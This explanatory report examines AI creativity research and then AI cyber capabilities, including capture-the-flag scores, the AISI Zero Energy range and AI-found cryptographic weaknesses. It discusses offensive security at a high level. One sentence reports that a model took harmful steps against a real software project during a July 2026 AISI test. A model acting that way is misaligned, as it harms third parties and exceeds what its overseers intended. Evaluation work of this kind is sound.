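Researchers don't yet know why models repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data, text written by other models, and alignment, which is training that makes a model follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Their own experiments don't separate these causes. Companies that train on similar data, or on one another's output, could also end up with similar models.

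Jiang and colleagues did find a way that post-training could reduce variety. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program trained to predict human ratings, to score answers during reinforcement learning. The team collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that people often disagreed about which was best. When several answers were about equally good on average, the reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well. If people like the river and the thief equally but a reward model scores the river slightly higher, reinforcement learning will make the river more common.

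This would resemble what happened in mathematics, where reinforcement learning made models more consistent but left them unable to find some solutions they could find before. To establish how much post-training contributes, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of a model's training the same. Nakajima and colleagues call for such experiments. They suspect that alignment makes models more conventional, but describe this as a hypothesis.

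### One kind of creativity or several

If creativity were a single ability, a model that did well on word lists should also do well on stories and code. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found some support for this, since GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on both word lists and short pieces of writing, but they compared only three models on writing. Texts by people scored higher than either GPT model's on most measures.

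Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityPrism*, made a broader comparison of 17 models on eight tasks covering divergent thinking (including the DAT), creative writing, and logical problems in mathematics and programming. One programming task bans a common technique, such as a particular kind of loop, so the model has to find another way. The team scored quality, novelty and diversity separately. By their definition, a model is diverse if its answers differ from each other and novel if they differ from what is usual, so it could be one without the other.

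Success in one domain rarely carried over to another. The largest models led smaller open ones by about 15% in writing and logic but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Novelty scores in particular correlated weakly or negatively with other scores. Hou and colleagues think this is partly because novelty is defined differently in each task. For example, a program counts as novel if it avoids the reference solutions, and a story if its word sequences are rare.

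*GENIE* (2026) splits the novelty of a story into features such as plot, setting, characters and style. A language model writes questions about each feature, for example where the story takes place, and answers them for the story and for a reference collection. The story's novelty on a question is the average difference between its answer and the others:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

Here dᵢ is the difference from the answer for story i, and m is the number of stories in the collection. A story set on a lighthouse ship scores high on setting if nearly all the others are set in small towns, even if its plot is ordinary. The measure detected changes to single features and ignored paraphrases, which would score as novel on a count of unusual word sequences. But the reference collection contained 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so a plot could score as novel and still be a cliché among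 human novelists.

The long-tail method of Wang, Huang and colleagues measures quality where novelty is highest, with novelty judged relative to a chosen body of text. It ranks a benchmark's questions by how unusual the questions and the models' answers are, then averages each model's quality over the most unusual questions, such as the top 20%. Across 15 benchmarks and 26 models, model rankings based on the unusual questions agreed better with people's preferences in creative writing than rankings based on the common ones.

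Wang, Huang and colleagues then tried methods meant to make models more creative. Most made the answers more novel but did not consistently improve their quality on the unusual questions. However, the team measured writing quality with a reward model, and such models are less reliable when several answers are about equally good.

### Borrowing from a distant field

People often get ideas by borrowing from an unrelated field. The inventor of Velcro got the idea from burrs stuck to his dog's fur. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether borrowing from a random source helps people and models equally. The researchers asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten everyday products. Half the people had to start from an unmet need of the product's users. The others had to borrow a property from a randomly assigned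 source, such as a cactus, an octopus or a symphony orchestra. The models did both tasks.

A language model rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same style, so that raters couldn't recognise the source by its phrasing. About a thousand people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5. Borrowing raised the average originality of human ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. Models scored higher on average than people did with both instructions, but borrowing didn't improve the models' scores overall.

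Almost any source helped people, but the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained only from sources distant from the product. Their originality rose by 0.12 points on the most distant half of the pairs and by 0.24 on the most distant tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that people without a source stick to ideas close to the product, so even a moderately distant source leads them to new ones. Models are trained on far more text than a person reads, and may already generate ideas that distant without help.

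The most original tenth of the borrowed human ideas matched the models' best for originality but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One person, given a pickle as inspiration, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

People tended to borrow how a thing looks or feels, while models borrowed how it works. Inspired by a cactus, people suggested a backpack with a thorny surface to deter thieves, whereas models suggested one that collects drinking water from the air. Human ideas that borrowed a mechanism were rated more useful than those that did not. One of the researchers classified all 1,400 borrowed ideas by what they borrowed, and a second judge might have classified some differently. The human participants were members of the public recruited online, and professional designers might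 borrow mechanisms more often.

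## Security tests: finding flaws that nobody planted

In a security test, a program can check whether the model retrieved a secret file or took control of a machine, just as a program can check solutions to AlphaEvolve's problems. Success is therefore less open to dispute than whether a thorny backpack is an original idea. The testers also state the goal, which the model has to work out for itself in ARC-AGI-3. How much a success reveals about novelty depends on what people already knew about the target's flaws.

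### Exercises with a known answer

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, a designer builds a small system with a weakness and hides a piece of text, called the flag, inside it. The player can reach the flag only by using the weakness. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, has a large set of these exercises. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

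Such a score measures skill, but it is weak evidence of novelty because the designer already knew the solution. Players also publish solutions to past competitions online, so a model may have read the answer to a reused exercise.

Other benchmarks use real flaws that developers have since repaired. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of them, CyberGym, which contains 1,507 such flaws. The model receives a description of a flaw and must make the program crash. The crash counts only if the repaired version survives the same input, which is meant to show that the model used the intended flaw. A model that found a different flaw, even one nobody knew about, would get no credit. If crashes from any flaw count, frontier models cause one more than 95% of the time.

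### The AI Cyber Challenge

Testers can also plant new flaws in real software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers inserted flaws into widely used open-source programs, and each team's system had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

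Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could count the ones the systems missed. But people had thought of every planted flaw, so a system could find them all without finding anything that would surprise an expert.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. These are better evidence of novelty because, as far as anyone knows, no text had pointed them out, although the programs' public code had probably been in the training data of the language models that the teams used. But a flaw that is new to everyone can still be ordinary. Programmers repeat the same kinds of mistake, so finding another example may take patience rather than insight. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

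### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave the model only to selected organisations. They would use it to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an *exploit*, which uses a known flaw to make software do something its owner did not authorise. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned the two skills together.

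The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

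The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, partly because no public benchmark was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Giving an older model the same budget to search the same code would show how much of the increase came from the new model.

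One of the hardest known tests was curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But it reported that the model had found no entirely new class of flaw. In Boden's terms, this suggests exploratory creativity of a very high standard. Two other companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which is combinational creativity.

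Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Its skill with exploits helps explain the fewer false alarms, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK government department DSIT and the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. Their staff had used frontier models to scan the government's own public code. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave models challenges in which they had to find flaws in real software and hardware that were not publicly known. The table shows the share of these challenges that each model solved.

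| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did much better than its predecessor, but the results also show that it is hard to rate the difficulty of such tests in advance, because nobody yet knows what the flaws are. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

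### A network with no intended way in

Attackers usually have to get through a whole network, not just one program. Testers imitate this with a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model works through on its own. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, contained a planted route of 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the route. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

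In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its designers did not plant a way in, so there was no intended solution for a model to recall or guess.

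| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

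Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this network reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). But every run used the same network, so Zero Energy is a single example of how models do against well-defended networks in general.

One limit on the result is that AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse or restrict help with hacking. This matters a great deal for judging what a member of the public could do with Astra, but less for judging what the model can discover.

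It matters more that Zero Energy had no security team watching, only automatic security controls. A model that learns by experimenting might attract attention on a real network, and the test can't show whether defenders would catch it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most company networks. This gave the models fewer possible ways in, but also less to search through.

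A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The test therefore shows that the models could take over the network from inside, but not that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

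AISI reports that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up help. Sol's failure suggests the solution wasn't obvious, although AISI notes Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

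The route through the network was new because the network was new. It may or may not have contained an idea that would be new to security researchers, as AISI's description is mostly about how the models worked. OpenAI's safety policy also uses the word "novel". It rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions, one of which is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. A new combination of familiar flaws could meet this condition, and it would be just as dangerous for a defender as a new concept. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

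AISI set the overall goal and the models chose the subgoals, as software agents usually do. Such choices can go badly wrong. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that a model took harmful steps against a real software project in a July 2026 test.

### Factoring records from existing software

An AI system can set a record in cryptography without any new mathematics. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers from their product alone. Most people would need a while to find the prime factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For numbers with hundreds of digits, a computer can check an answer in an instant, but finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing.

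Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits (250 decimal digits) since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude.

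Nobody had known these factors before, but the methods used to find them were not new. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Lu and Weis ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. This is skilled engineering, and Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. But the records are weak evidence that AI can find new ideas in cryptography.

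### Weaknesses that cryptographers could examine

Two results from July 2026 are stronger evidence of new ideas. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

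Anthropic described both attacks publicly, but outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES one. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone who has the code can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result makes an attack faster, which has no such simple test. A Lean proof can help, but an expert still has to check that the theorem expresses the intended claim, as with the mathematical proofs of October.

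### The December announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Each company made its discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the algorithms have. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

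The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Such secrecy is normal in security, because a published weakness helps attackers until everyone has replaced the affected systems. But it prevents outsiders from doing what they did with HAWK.

Both companies have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such a switch is expensive and disruptive, so they evidently believe the weaknesses are serious. That doesn't show that the ideas used to find them were new, because an old idea can also expose a serious weakness.

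The separate discoveries also make a simple error less likely. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, the latest models may have been able to find them easily. Litt suspected the same of a mathematical proof that several groups produced at about the same time.

### What government confirmation adds

Government agencies are the only outsiders known to have received details. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The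 Rupture Brief, 2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Both could be right if the weaknesses are serious but still hard to exploit.

The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency went further, confirming that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The United States had briefed the agency, so this confirmation isn't fully independent, and it is unclear how much of the work the agency's own experts repeated.

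An intelligence service is unusually able to judge whether a cryptographic idea is new, because part of the field's history is secret. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the system now known as RSA. Three researchers in the United States invented it independently and published it a few years later. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, so a search of published papers before then would have missed it. But secrecy also makes an agency's statements harder to trust, because if American or British codebreakers had already known about the December weaknesses, they would have had good reason not to admit it.

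Confirming that a finding is real may not show how much it affects. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a standard used in online finance.

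It is possible to prove that you have a method without revealing it. In 1535, the Italian mathematician Tartaglia solved thirty problems set by a rival, which showed that he could solve a type of cubic equation, but he kept his method secret. A company that could fully break a system could prove it in a similar way, by breaking a key chosen by an outsider. The joint statement includes no such demonstration. One may be impossible, because a weakness can make an attack much faster but still too slow to carry out.

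Even a successful demonstration would not show where the idea came from. The joint statement credits the discoveries to researchers who were testing models, but does not explain how much of the work the models did. Finding the weaknesses might have required a new mathematical concept, or only a combination of known results that nobody had tried. Cryptographers will be able to tell which once they can read the methods, but that may not happen until most of the affected systems are out of use.
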